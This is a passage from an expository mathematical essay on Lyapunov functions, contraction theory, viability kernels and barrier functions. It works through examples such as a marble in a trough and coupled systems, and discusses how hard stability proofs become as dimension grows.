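For a pendulum clock recovering from a push, such a function decreases until the regular swing returns, then stays constant. For a system that is recurrent everywhere, the theorem holds trivially, because the function can be constant across all states. Lewis also cautions that the dynamics inside the chain-recurrent part can be extremely complicated.

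Even optimization methods can fall into cycles. In *Provable non-accelerations of the heavy-ball method*, Goujaud, Taylor and Dieuleveut (2023) studied smooth, strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have a single minimum. They showed that, for every choice of step size and momentum, the method either has no significant speed advantage over gradient descent on quadratic losses or can cycle forever through a finite set of points on some loss in this class. Their examples had two variables. Fotopoulos, Helcig and colleagues (2026) extended the negative result to losses of one variable in *Non-Acceleration of the Heavy-Ball Method in 1D*.

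Hernanz (2026), in *The Optimal Rate Constant of Heavy-Ball Momentum on Smooth Strongly Convex Functions*, reports that the tuning that is fastest on quadratics fails to converge on some losses once κ reaches the modest value of 9 + 4√5, or about 18. Hernanz also gives a safer tuning for κ of at least 400, with nearly the same momentum but much smaller steps when κ is large. The proof that this tuning works holds in every dimension and uses a slightly altered version of the mechanical energy as its Lyapunov function. For large κ, the best possible tuning is about four times as fast as gradient descent on smooth strongly convex losses.

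A conserved quantity can also rule out a strict Lyapunov function. If a pipe connects two identical tanks, water flows between them until the levels are equal. If the target is one liter in each tank but the tanks start with three liters in total, they end with 1.5 liters each, because the total never changes. The target therefore does not attract all the states around it, so it has no strict Lyapunov function. Bressan and colleagues prove this for any conserved quantity that varies near the target. The guarantee still holds for starting states with the right total, but those states have measure zero in the full state space.

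These results make some claims about missing Lyapunov functions harder to support. Sohl-Dickstein's example of runaway sexual selection shows that the fitness of a species can fall, so fitness is not a Lyapunov function for evolution. To rule out every other function, we would need an example of recurrence, such as three types of animal that keep displacing one another in turn, as in rock, paper, scissors. Sohl-Dickstein also notes that the directions of motion in reinforcement learning do not all follow steepest descent on a single landscape. This does not rule out a Lyapunov function, because the same is true of the marble in ordinary geometry, and W still falls along every trajectory.

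### Which function, how large a basin, how fast

The looser reading of "fixed loss" in the measure-zero claim is a weak requirement, because the converse theorems show that every system with an asymptotically stable equilibrium lowers some function throughout the basin of attraction. By the 2012 theorem, this is steepest descent in a suitable metric, away from the equilibrium. Calling a system an optimizer in this sense says little more than that it has an attractor. If the loss f is instead chosen in advance, ∇f · F must be negative at every relevant state except the target.

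Asymptotic stability also doesn't guarantee a large basin, which can be as little as a millimeter wide. Suppose a quantity x changes at the rate −x + x³. The equilibrium at 0 is stable, and x returns to it from 0.9 but grows without bound from 1.1. The function V = x² changes at the rate −2x²(1 − x²), which is negative whenever x is between −1 and 1 and is not 0. Vladimir Zubov proved that any asymptotically stable equilibrium has a Lyapunov function that, like this one, is below 1 throughout the basin and approaches 1 at its edge. Finding that function would reveal the whole basin, but most Lyapunov functions that people find in practice cover only part of it.

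The speed at which V falls means little by itself. *Existence of complete Lyapunov functions with prescribed orbital derivative* (Giesl, Hafstein and Suhr, 2022) shows that one can choose the rate of fall beforehand on any closed and bounded set of states that avoids the chain-recurrent part. For example, a marble in air and a marble in honey each have a function that falls by exactly one unit per second on such a set. To learn how fast a marble settles, one has to relate V to the distance from the resting state. For the marble in air, W always lies between 0.75 and 1.25 times x² + v², and it shrinks in proportion to e^(−t/2). The distance from (0, 0) is therefore never more than 1.3e^(−t/4) times its starting value, so less than 1% of it is left after 20 units of time.

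## What does contraction add to a guarantee of progress?

A Lyapunov function measures how far a trajectory is from a target, so we usually need to know where the target is before we can choose the function. Contraction instead compares trajectories with each other. A system contracts if the distance between any two of its trajectories shrinks at least exponentially, so they converge to each other wherever they start.

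The marble in the trough is a contracting system. If we release two marbles from different states in identical troughs, the gap between their states obeys the same equations as a single marble, because those equations are linear. So W, applied to the gap, shrinks as fast as it does for a single marble.

### The matrix inequality

In a nonlinear system, a very small vector δ between two trajectories changes according to the linear equation dδ/dt = A(z)δ, though a large gap follows no simple rule. Here A(z) is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of F at the state z. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th component of F changes as the j-th component of the state increases.

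The distance also needs a metric, here a symmetric matrix M(z) that gives δ the squared length δᵀMδ, which is positive unless δ is zero. M can vary from state to state. In the form that Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine gave the theory in 1998, a system contracts at rate λ > 0 if, at every state,

dM/dt + MA + AᵀM ≤ −2λM

Here dM/dt is the rate at which M changes as the state moves along its trajectory. The inequality between matrices means that for every vector u, multiplying each side by uᵀ on the left and u on the right gives numbers in that order. The left side is what appears when we differentiate the squared length:

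d(δᵀMδ)/dt = δᵀ(dM/dt + MA + AᵀM)δ ≤ −2λ δᵀMδ

The squared length therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2λt), and the length at least as fast as e^(−λt). If two trajectories start far apart, we can join their starting states by the shortest curve and divide it into tiny segments. Each segment shrinks at least this fast, so the whole curve does too. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, also prove the converse, that a system whose trajectories all converge exponentially has a metric that satisfies the inequality.

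For the marble, A has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, −0.5). If M has the rows (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1), then δᵀMδ is W applied to the gap, and the left side of the inequality equals −0.5M, so the rate λ is 0.25. With ordinary distance, the inequality holds only for λ = 0, because two marbles with different positions and the same velocity don't immediately start to approach each other. A system that satisfies the inequality with λ = 0 is semi-contracting, so distances never grow but need not shrink.

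A nonlinear system is not, in general, guaranteed to be stable when the eigenvalues of A have negative real parts at every state. *RNNs of RNNs* (Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine, 2021) points out that several machine learning papers relied on this condition as a test of stability.

If the rule of motion does not change with time, a contracting system has exactly one equilibrium, and every trajectory approaches it exponentially. To see why, compare a trajectory with a copy of itself that runs one second ahead. The distance between the two shrinks by at least a fixed factor every second, so the trajectory moves less each second and has to settle at a point. For maps, the corresponding condition in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) is that each step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most some constant below 1.

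A contracting system whose rule changes with time may never settle. Tsukamoto and colleagues give the example dx/dt = −x + e^t, which contracts at rate 1. Runs that start at 0 and at 10 are 0.07 apart after five units of time, but both are near 74 and growing without bound.

A strict Lyapunov function does not stop runs from temporarily separating. In another of their examples, the state (x₁, x₂) moves at the rates −x₁ + x₁x₂ and −x₁² − x₂. The squared distance from the origin falls at the same relative rate everywhere, so every run makes steady progress. But if two runs start very close to (0, 3) and differ slightly in x₁, the gap between them grows to about 2.5 times its original size before shrinking.

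### How much error a disturbance leaves

Suppose something pushes the system off course, adding to its arrow a vector of length at most d, measured in M. Let D be the distance between the disturbed run and an undisturbed one. Contraction removes at least λD per unit of time, and the disturbance adds at most d, so

dD/dt ≤ −λD + d

D must fall whenever it exceeds d/λ. The initial difference fades, and the remaining error is at most d/λ, however long the disturbance lasts.

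Converting this to ordinary distance costs an extra factor. If the eigenvalues of M always lie between m_min and m_max, and d is now the ordinary length of the disturbance, Tsukamoto and colleagues show that the remaining error is at most

(d/λ) √(m_max/m_min)

For the marble, the eigenvalues of M are 0.75 and 1.25, so the factor is about 1.3. Gusts of wind that change its acceleration by up to 0.1 can therefore move its state by at most about 0.52. This bound is cautious, since a steady push of 0.1 moves the marble by only 0.1, and a push that rises and falls smoothly in time with its swings builds up a swing of only 0.2. When M stretches some directions far more than others, the factor can be large enough to make the guarantee useless.

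For a map that multiplies distances by at most a at each step, the corresponding error is d/(1 − a), with the same extra factor. A different bound applies to random noise, because two runs with independent noise never agree exactly. If M is constant, the average squared distance between the two runs settles below a level proportional to the noise variance divided by 2λ.

The target may also move during a run. In *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, Bullo, Coogan and colleagues consider a system that depends on a changing parameter θ and contracts at rate c for each fixed θ. If changing θ by one unit changes dx/dt at any given state by at most ℓ, the state ends up no further from the moving equilibrium than ℓ/c² times the top speed of θ. One factor of 1/c comes from how far the equilibrium moves when θ changes, and the other from how far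 the state lags behind. For example, dx/dt = −2(x − θ) has c = ℓ = 2, and if θ rises by one unit per unit of time, x ends up trailing θ by 0.5, which equals the bound. They also show that an added correction removes the lag entirely if the system can measure how fast θ is changing.

### When steepest descent contracts

A system with a strict Lyapunov function follows steepest descent in a suitable metric, at least away from equilibria, but this does not mean that it contracts. Wensing and Slotine (2018), in *Beyond Convexity*, determine when steepest descent contracts in its own metric. They study natural gradient descent, which is steepest descent of a loss f in a metric M:

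dz/dt = −M(z)⁻¹∇f(z)

They prove that this system contracts at rate α in the metric M if and only if f is geodesically α-strongly convex in M. A geodesic is a path whose short stretches are the shortest possible in the metric. Geodesic α-strong convexity means that f curves upward along every geodesic, with a second derivative with respect to length of at least α. In the ordinary metric, geodesics are straight lines and the condition is ordinary strong convexity.

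Their example is the Rosenbrock function, a standard test for optimization methods:

f = 100(x₁² − x₂)² + (x₁ − 1)²

The Rosenbrock loss, 100(x₁² − x₂)² + (x₁ − 1)², has its minimum at (1, 1), on the floor of a long curved valley. It is far from convex, since it equals 4 at (−1, 1) and 0 at (1, 1) but 101 halfway between them. In the coordinates z₁ = 10(x₁² − x₂) and z₂ = x₁ − 1, however, the loss is z₁² + z₂², a round bowl. Natural gradient descent with the Euclidean metric in these coordinates contracts at rate 2. A run that starts at (−1, 1) follows the valley floor through (0, 0) toward (1, 1), and its distance from the minimum in this metric shrinks as e^(−2t).

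Some contraction metrics do not come from any change of coordinates. Wensing and Slotine show that plain gradient descent on x₁² + x₂² + x₁²x₂² contracts at rate 2 in a curved metric M of this kind. At (2, 2) the loss curves downward along one diagonal, so two nearby runs on either side of that point along the diagonal initially separate at a rate of 6 in ordinary distance. Measured in M, the gap between them is already shrinking, because a gap of the same ordinary length is longer under M at (2, 2) than it is closer to the minimum.

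### Building large systems from contracting parts

Contraction can be useful in high dimensions because it sometimes carries over from the parts of a system to the whole. The connections matter, though. Kozachkov and colleagues note that joining two stable systems can produce an unstable one, even if both are linear. Consider two quantities that each contract at rate 1 on their own, joined by couplings p and q:

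dx/dt = −x + py

dy/dt = −y + qx

With p = q = 2, each quantity drives the other upward, and their sum grows exponentially. At least three kinds of connection prevent this growth.

In a hierarchy, influence runs one way, as when p = 0. The whole system then contracts as long as the coupling is bounded, and we can add further levels in the same way.

Negative feedback also preserves contraction at any strength. With p = 2 and q = −2, the two couplings are equal and opposite, so they cancel in MA + AᵀM and the whole system still contracts at rate 1. If the parts contract in different metrics, the couplings have to cancel in those metrics. Kozachkov and colleagues used this rule to train groups of recurrent neural networks, which feed their own state back in at each step. In one version, they fixed the contracting subnetworks and trained only the connections between them. They tested the groups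 on images presented one pixel at a time and report the best results so far among recurrent networks with a stability guarantee.

The third possibility is weak coupling, which does not depend on the signs of the couplings. Gokhale, Davydov and Bullo (2023) give the general rule in *Contractivity of Distributed Optimization and Nash Seeking Dynamics*. It uses a matrix with minus each part's contraction rate on the diagonal and, in every other position, the largest influence one part can have on another. If all eigenvalues of this matrix have negative real parts, the whole contracts. For two parts, this condition requires the product of the couplings to be smaller than the product of the rates. With p = q = 0.5, the product of the couplings is 0.25 and the product of the rates is 1, so the whole contracts, at rate 0.5.

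The number of parts affects this rule only through the total influence on each part. If every part contracts at rate 1 and the others together influence it by at most 0.5, the whole system contracts, whether it has ten parts or a million. If instead every pair of parts has a coupling of 0.01, the total influence on each part grows with the number of parts. A system of 50 such parts contracts, but one of 1,000 diverges if all the couplings are positive.

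A hierarchy has no such threshold, but errors can build up along it because each level's error disturbs the next. Suppose each level contracts at rate 1, receives a steady disturbance d, and also takes in twice the error of the level above. The errors are then d, 3d, 7d and so on, reaching 1,023d at the tenth level. The whole system still contracts, but the error that remains can grow exponentially with the number of levels. If each level takes in half the error of the level above instead of twice, no level's error exceeds 2d.

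### Only one outcome

If a system has two equilibria, two runs, one starting at each, stay the same distance apart forever. No choice of metric can make that distance shrink, so a system with several stable outcomes cannot contract over its whole state space. For example, in a trough with two dips, two marbles released on either side of the ridge end up in different dips.

Some systems are meant to have many possible outcomes, which contraction rules out. A Hopfield network, for example, is a simple model of memory in which each equilibrium can store a pattern, and the starting state determines which pattern the network recalls. *Contraction and k-contraction in Lurie systems with applications to networked systems* (2022) cites conditions under which a network of n neurons has 3ⁿ equilibria, or about 59,000 for ten neurons. Contraction is also ruled out for a program that has to choose among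 answers if the choice emerges from its own state as it runs. If an input from outside the state fixes the choice, the system can contract to a different equilibrium for each input, like the system that follows θ.

Properties weaker than contraction allow several outcomes. *k-Contraction* (2020) generalizes the theory from lengths to areas and volumes. In a 2-contracting system, small patches of surface lose area exponentially, although distances within them may grow. This rules out cycles, because a cycle would be a fixed boundary around a surface whose area must shrink to zero. *A sufficient condition for 2-contraction of a feedback interconnection* (2024) notes that if a 2-contracting system's rule does not change with time, every bounded trajectory approaches the set of equilibria. Bounded runs therefore settle, but not necessarily in the same place.

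A system can also contract in only part of its state space. *A state-space characterization of reliability in FitzHugh-Nagumo neurons and networks* (2025) uses this property to study whether a neuron responds the same way each time it receives the same stimulus. The distance between two trajectories shrinks exponentially whenever both are in the same contraction region, but it may grow at other times.

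Semi-contraction is a slightly weaker condition than contraction. If gradient descent semi-contracts and at least one run stays bounded, Wensing and Slotine prove that every run approaches a global minimum and that the global minima form one connected set. This set resembles the valleys of equally good solutions that researchers find when training large neural networks. But the losses of these networks often have saddle points, where nearby runs separate, and a strict saddle point rules out semi-contraction over the whole space. Wensing and Slotine therefore suggest applying their results to regions without saddle points.

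### Agreeing on the wrong target

Suppose a heating system adjusts its output smoothly to hold a room at 20 degrees, but its thermometer reads two degrees too high. Rooms that start at 10 and 15 degrees will both approach 18 degrees, so the system contracts but always misses its target.

Wensing and Slotine give a condition that excludes this. If a system contracts, its rule does not change with time, and a cost V never rises along any trajectory, then all runs approach a global minimum of V. This is because every state z leads to the single equilibrium z*, and V cannot rise on the way, so V(z*) is at most V(z). If we specify V in advance, this shows that the runs all approach the intended target. The marble's energy meets the condition even though it is not a strict Lyapunov function, so we do not need LaSalle's principle. In the faulty heating system, the distance from 20 degrees does not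 meet the condition, because a room that starts at 20 degrees cools to 18.

A one-dimensional map separates the two kinds of error. Let e(t) be the error after t steps, with

e(t+1) = a e(t) + b + noise

The factor a, between 0 and 1, is how much of the error survives each step. The constant b is a consistent push in one direction, and the noise is independent at each step, with mean 0 and variance σ². Averaging over many runs turns the mean error m into am + b at each step and the variance v into a²v + σ². If a is below 1, both settle where a further step no longer changes them:

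mean error = b/(1 − a)

variance = σ²/(1 − a²)

Without noise, every run would converge to the same point, b/(1 − a), which is off target unless b is zero. If a = 1, nothing corrects the error. If the error starts at zero, its mean after t steps is bt and its variance is σ²t, so the squared bias (the square of the mean error) grows as t² and the variance only as t. If a is above 1, both grow exponentially.

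The following numbers are illustrative, not measured from a real system, and assume b = 0.1, σ² = 1 and no initial error. The variance share is the variance divided by the sum of the squared bias and the variance. Hägele and colleagues measure the corresponding quantity in language models and call it error-incoherence.

| Steps | a | Squared bias | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
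| 10 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 4.6 | 92% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 5.3 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 5.3 | 84% |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% |

After ten steps, the variance share is almost the same with and without correction. After 1,000 steps, the uncorrected runs have more than 1,700 times the total error of the corrected runs, and most of it is bias. Stronger correction raises the variance share. With a = 0.5, the squared bias settles at 0.04 and the variance at 1.33, so variance makes up 97% of the error, even though both are smaller than with a = 0.9. A high variance share is therefore poor evidence that a system lacks correction.

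These figures assume that b is the same in every run. If each run instead draws its own fixed b from a distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the uncorrected runs drift in different directions. After 1,000 steps the total error still averages 11,000, but all of it is now variance, which grows as t² in the long run.

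## What if the goal is to stay within limits?

A doctor keeping a patient alive and an engineer keeping a power grid near 50 hertz have to keep certain quantities within limits for as long as the system runs, rather than bring the system to one particular state. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe this difference with two terms from computer science. A safety property means that bad things never happen, and a liveness property means that good things eventually do. Staying inside a set is a safety property, while convergence to an equilibrium is a liveness property. Ames and colleagues argue that control theory has paid much less attention to safety than to liveness.

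### Nagumo's theorem

The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed viability theory to study systems that have to stay within limits. In the lecture notes *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, Aubin (1999) calls a set K of permitted states viable if, from every state in K, at least one trajectory stays in K. He calls K invariant if every trajectory that starts in K stays there. For a patient, viability requires that some course of treatment keeps them within the limits, and invariance requires that every course does.

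Mitio Nagumo found the basic test in 1942. If K is closed (it includes its boundary) and the rule of motion is continuous, trajectories can stay in K if and only if the arrow at every state of K is tangent to K or points inward. Only the boundary needs checking, because interior states pass automatically. In his notes, Aubin also requires that speeds grow at most in proportion to distance, so that no trajectory goes to infinity in finite time.

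The proof in Aubin's notes builds a trajectory from short steps. Each step follows the arrow and then moves to the nearest state in K. Because the arrow never points out of K, this correction shrinks faster than the step as the steps get shorter. In the limit, the path is a true trajectory that never leaves K.

If K consists of the states where some smooth function B is zero or positive, the test becomes

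dB/dt ≥ 0 wherever B = 0

Ames and colleagues point out that the gradient of B must be nonzero on the boundary. For example, B = x³ describes the set of x at or above zero. If x falls at a constant rate of 1, it leaves this set, but dB/dt = −3x² is zero at the boundary, so the test would wrongly pass.

Suppose the marble in the trough must stay within 1 of the bottom but may have any velocity. At x = 1, the position changes at the rate v, so the arrow points out of the permitted set whenever v is positive. The set is therefore not viable, although much of it is safe. With k = 1 and c = 0.5, a marble that passes the bottom at a speed of 1.4 turns around just before the limit, while one that passes at 1.5 exceeds it.

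### Kernels and capture basins

The viability kernel of K is the set of starting states from which some choice of actions keeps the system in K forever. It is the largest viable subset of K. From any state outside the kernel, the system will leave K whatever actions are chosen, though it may stay in K for a long time first. The marble has no actions to choose, so its kernel is the set of states from which it never passes the limit.

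The capture basin of a target is the set of states from which some choice of actions reaches the target in finite time. Aubin calls the set of states from which the system can reach the target before leaving K the viable-capture basin. If the target is for the marble to be almost at rest at the bottom, the capture basin is the entire plane, because every marble in the ideal trough settles. The viable-capture basin excludes the marble that passes the bottom at 1.5, because it breaks the limit before it settles.

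Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, apply these ideas to a model of the climate and the economy with three variables: carbon in the atmosphere, economic output, and knowledge about renewable energy. The limits are a maximum for carbon and a minimum for output, and the available actions are slower growth and a shift in energy sources. Kittel and colleagues define a "shelter", where the system stays within the limits without intervention, and a larger "manageable region", where it can stay within them if someone keeps intervening. From some manageable states, the system can reach the shelter only by temporarily breaking a limit, so avoiding any violation means managing the system forever.

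They also note that if the system can stay at the target once it arrives, the viable-capture basin lies inside the viability kernel. The kernel does not always lie inside the basin, as a system with one variable shows.

### A kernel that fills half the permitted range

Let x change at the rate x + u, where u is an action between −1 and 1, and let the limits be −2 and 2. When u = 0, any nonzero x moves further from zero. At x = 2, the strongest correction, u = −1, still leaves x rising at a rate of 1, so the permitted interval is not viable. At x = 1, the same correction exactly cancels the drift.

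The kernel is the interval from −1 to 1, where choosing u = −x keeps the state still. Outside it, the drift is stronger than any correction. x passes 2 within 0.69 units of time if it starts at 1.5, and within 4.6 if it starts at 1.01. A system can therefore be well within its limits, and remain there for a while, even though it is already certain to break them.

If the target is the interval from −0.1 to 0.1, every state strictly between −1 and 1 can reach it. The state x = 1 cannot, because the strongest correction only holds it in place, so it belongs to the kernel but not to the capture basin.

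### Many independent copies

For d independent copies of this system, each with its own action, the permitted states form a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 4. The whole system can stay within its limits only if every copy can, so the kernel is a cube with sides of length 2. It fills (2/4)^d, or 2^(−d), of the permitted volume. For ten copies this is about one part in a thousand, and for a hundred it is less than one part in 10^30.

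Yet the kernel of a hundred copies can be described very briefly as the set of states where all hundred numbers lie between −1 and 1. The proof that the system can stay there is just as short, because u = −x works for every copy. Each condition halves the remaining volume, so d conditions are just enough to reduce it to a fraction of 2^(−d), and a small volume therefore does not imply many constraints.

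Even a kernel with no volume can have a short description. Suppose the copies must share a single action u. Any difference between two copies then grows exponentially, whatever u is, because u affects both equally. The copies can stay within the limits only if they all start at the same value, between −1 and 1. For two or more copies, this kernel is a line segment of measure zero, but d − 1 equations and one interval describe it completely.

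The blog post by Hägele and colleagues refers to the number of constraints, and these examples show that nobody can infer that number from how rare suitable states are. As with rare systems, rarity matters mainly to someone picking at random. That person would need about 10^30 tries to find a viable starting state for a hundred copies.

The examples are unusually simple, and other couplings could produce a kernel whose boundary takes many more conditions to describe. Kittel and colleagues estimate kernels by dividing the state space into a grid, which requires a lot of computation when there are many dimensions.

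### Barrier functions

A certificate is a function or set whose checked properties prove that a system makes progress or stays within limits. Lyapunov functions are certificates of progress. For limits, the usual certificate is a barrier function, which extends Nagumo's condition from the boundary to the whole set. In its simplest form, the condition on B is that at every state some action gives

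dB/dt ≥ −γB

for a fixed positive number γ. On the boundary, B is zero and this is Nagumo's condition. Further inside, B may fall, but it has to fall more slowly as it approaches zero.

For a single copy, B = 1 − x² satisfies the condition throughout the kernel. With γ = 1, every action is allowed while x is between −1/3 and 1/3. The action can be at most 0.25 at x = 0.5 and at most about −0.79 at x = 0.9, and it must be −1 at x = 1. The function 4 − x², which describes the original limits, fails because no action can keep it from becoming negative once x reaches 2. The designer therefore has to find a viable set before using a barrier function to certify it.

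Ames and colleagues use barrier functions as filters. When a separate controller, designed for some task, proposes an action, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies the inequality. If the controller proposes u = 1 at x = 0.5, the filter reduces it to 0.25. At x = 0.2, the filter leaves the same proposal unchanged. For d copies, the filter checks d inequalities. The d barrier functions can be combined into one by taking the smallest of the d values of 1 − x², but the resulting function has kinks where two copies tie for the smallest value. *Viscosity CBFs* (2025) extends the theory to functions with kinks, because the usual smoothness requirement is stronger than necessary for the guarantee.

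A Lyapunov function V also provides barriers. V never rises, so a system that starts with V at or below some level c stays there. *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) therefore uses c − V as a barrier function. But Ames and colleagues consider this more restrictive than necessary, because it also prevents the system from leaving any of the smaller level sets. For example, lowering V = x² at x = 0.5 requires an action below −0.5, while the barrier function above allows any action up to 0.25, so x can move outward as long as it slows down near the edge.

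*Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (2020) proves that any system that stays safe under small disturbances has a barrier function that is also a Lyapunov function. This function shows that the set as a whole is stable, though the system need not approach any single state in it. Ames and colleagues show that if the barrier condition also holds outside the set, a system pushed out by noise will return. The copies cannot recover this way because the available action is too weak beyond 1.

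### Survival as a goal

To explain what living things do, the psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby defined adaptive systems as those that keep "essential variables", such as temperature, pressure and pulse rate, within limits (*Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, 2026). A system that can also change how it responds is "ultrastable", and it need not be alive. Unlike the definition of a goal as an attractor, this account does not require a system to return to any particular state.

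Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) formalize this goal in a way that covers both thermostats and organisms in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. An observer chooses a "good set" of joint states of the agent and its environment. The agent is a good regulator if this set contains a non-empty subset that the combined system never leaves. They prove that an observer can then interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its senses, though these beliefs may be trivial. The goal is part of the observer's interpretation rather than a physical property of the system.

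Their definition is deliberately minimal, so a single state can satisfy it. Suppose a number doubles at every step and the good set is everything between −2 and 2. The system qualifies because the state 0 never leaves, even though every other starting state eventually does. The size of the surviving set and its robustness to disturbances therefore matter a great deal.

*Viability Space Decomposition* (McShaffrey and Beer, 2026) maps which starting states lead to survival. Its simplest model is a cell containing two kinds of molecule, each of which helps to produce the other. The cell dies if either concentration falls below 0.1 or if their sum exceeds 20, which makes it burst. A simulation of a million starting states found one region where the cell survives and three where it dies, one for each limit. Some of the cells that burst would have reached a healthy equilibrium if they could have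 survived exceeding the limit on the way.

The borders between these regions can be found from a few special points. At one point on the limit where the cell bursts, the state just touches the limit and then recovers. Tracing the trajectory backward in time from this point gives a curve that separates the cells that survive from those that burst. McShaffrey and Beer call this curve a mortality manifold. In a second model, where the cell can also move toward food, this method revealed two thin fatal regions that did not show up in simulations of a million starting states for each of nine positions.

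Their third model has two interacting cells, one of which cannot survive alone. Together they can settle at an equilibrium that keeps both alive. Mapping every outcome for N such cells requires considering 2^N combinations of living and dead cells, which is about a million for 20 cells. But the number of constraints the cells must satisfy to stay alive grows only linearly, because each cell has two limits, so 20 cells have 40.

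Researchers have also proposed viability as a design principle for AI. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) gives artificial agents internal variables for their own condition and penalizes them when these variables leave their preferred ranges. This is meant to prevent success at a task from making up for severe internal instability. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) applies Ashby's ideas to agents built on large AI models and adds a slow outer loop that revises the limits after repeated violations. This could help if the original limits were badly chosen. But if the agent can move its limits whenever it breaks them, staying within them no longer guarantees anything, just as a measure of progress chosen after the fact is too easy to satisfy.

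### Is persistence enough?

Staying within limits seems too weak a condition, on its own, to count as optimization. A brick on a table stays within any reasonable limits on its position, and nobody would call it an optimizer. A frictionless marble stays within limits on its energy forever without converging to any state. For any system with bounded trajectories, an observer can set the limits wide enough that the system never breaks them.

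López-Díaz and Gershenson object to treating every persistent system as an agent. For them, it matters where the limits come from. They define goal-directedness as "viability-biased maintenance", in which a system's own organization steers it toward states that support its continued existence. A cell makes and repairs the membranes and enzymes that keep it alive. A flame does not rebuild the conditions that sustain it, and a thermostat's limits come from its designer. They propose testing for this by disrupting a part and checking whether the system restores, replaces or works around it. They describe their criteria as conceptual so far.

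This reply separates cells from flames, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a machine optimizes, because a chess program's goal also comes from its designer and the program still pursues it effectively. For machines, it may be more useful to compare the kernel with actions to the kernel without them, which is how Kittel and colleagues distinguish the manageable region from the shelter. The difference between the two kernels shows how much of a system's persistence depends on its actions. For the brick, the two are identical. For the system that changes at the rate x + u, the kernel without actions is the single state x = 0, and actions enlarge it to the interval from −1 to 1.

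Even then, staying within limits does not involve steady progress. Aubin's notes define the exit time as the longest that the system can remain in K from a given start. Maximizing it is an optimization problem, but the exit time is infinite everywhere in the kernel, so no state there is better than another by this measure. A controller can keep a patient alive or a grid stable indefinitely without making the "monotonic progress toward a goal" that Hägele and colleagues describe.

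## Does proving steady progress get exponentially harder with dimension?

Hägele and colleagues' exponential claim seems to make the most sense if each "constraint" is a case to check, like one trial release of the marbles, but they may have meant something else. A Lyapunov function V proves progress only if it falls at every state except the target, so someone who knows nothing else about the system has to check the whole state space. Dividing each of d axes into ten intervals gives a grid of 10^d cells, and each cell needs its own inequality requiring V to fall everywhere inside it. Four dimensions require 10,000 inequalities, but fifty require 10^50, and a computer that checked a billion cells per second would need about 3 × 10^33 years.

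### One inequality per cell

A single calculation can cover all of the infinitely many states in a cell if we know how quickly dV/dt can vary. Suppose the state space is a cube with sides of length 1, and dV/dt changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. If dV/dt is below −0.1 at the center of a cell, it is negative throughout the cell as long as no corner is more than 0.1 from the center. In d dimensions, the corners of a cell with sides of length h are h√d/2 from its center. In four dimensions, ten intervals per axis are just enough. In fifty dimensions, the corners of a cell of the same size are much further from its center, so each axis needs 36 intervals and the grid has about 10^78 cells.

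*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses a more efficient version of this check. The program starts with one large box and splits a box in two only when it cannot yet determine whether the inequality holds there. The paper proves that the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the dimension d in the worst case. If the tested function's slope and curvature are both bounded, the exponent falls from d to d/2.

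These counts depend on the method of checking and on the margin by which V falls. In any dimension, V must fall at every one of infinitely many states. If the inequalities in different cells depend on each other, a much shorter calculation can establish all of them.

### One matrix inequality for every state

Linear systems are the clearest case. If dz/dt = Az, where A is a matrix with d rows and d columns, we can look for a Lyapunov function of the form V = zᵀPz, where P is a symmetric matrix. Then

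dV/dt = zᵀ(AᵀP + PA)z

V falls at every state except the target if the matrix in brackets is negative definite, meaning that the right-hand side is negative for every nonzero z. This single matrix inequality replaces the whole grid. P has d(d+1)/2 unknown entries, which is 10 for four dimensions and 1,275 for fifty. These entries determine V and dV/dt everywhere, so the cells are no longer independent.

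*Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (Ahmadi and Parrilo, 2013) describes a standard procedure that finds P by solving AᵀP + PA = −I, then checks that V is positive using the signs of d determinants. The number of steps grows roughly as d³. If there is no solution, or V is not positive, the system is not asymptotically stable, so the procedure always gives an answer. For the marble in the trough, P has the rows (2.25, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), and the two determinants are 2.25 and 4.25. This V is the one Massera's construction gives.

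A similar calculation works near an equilibrium of a nonlinear system, where the linear part of the rule usually dominates. Ahmadi and Parrilo note that for polynomial systems of any degree, this calculation decides in polynomial time whether nearby trajectories converge exponentially. It does not show how far from the equilibrium a trajectory can start and still converge.

### Weakly coupled parts

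Many large systems consist of smaller parts that influence each other only weakly. Suppose two parts have their own functions V₁ and V₂, which satisfy

dV₁/dt ≤ −V₁ + 0.5V₂

dV₂/dt ≤ −V₂ + 0.5V₁

Adding the two lines shows that V₁ + V₂ falls at a rate of at least half its value. Conditions that keep the parts' influence on each other small enough for this argument are called small-gain conditions. The rule for weakly coupled contracting systems is closely related.

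This can greatly reduce the number of cells. Suppose a fifty-dimensional system consists of 25 two-dimensional parts, and each part responds to only one neighbor. The inequality for each part involves four variables. With ten intervals per axis, 25 grids of 10,000 cells each are enough, for a total of 250,000 cells instead of 10^50.

Grüne (2020), in *Overcoming the curse of dimensionality for approximating Lyapunov functions*, used a small-gain theorem to show how large a neural network has to be to store such a function. The theorem allows nonlinear influences, and it gives a Lyapunov function that is a sum of one function per part. To store an arbitrary smooth function of d variables with an error of at most ε, a network may need on the order of ε^(−d) neurons. With the sum, the number is on the order of

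d^(b+1) ε^(−b)

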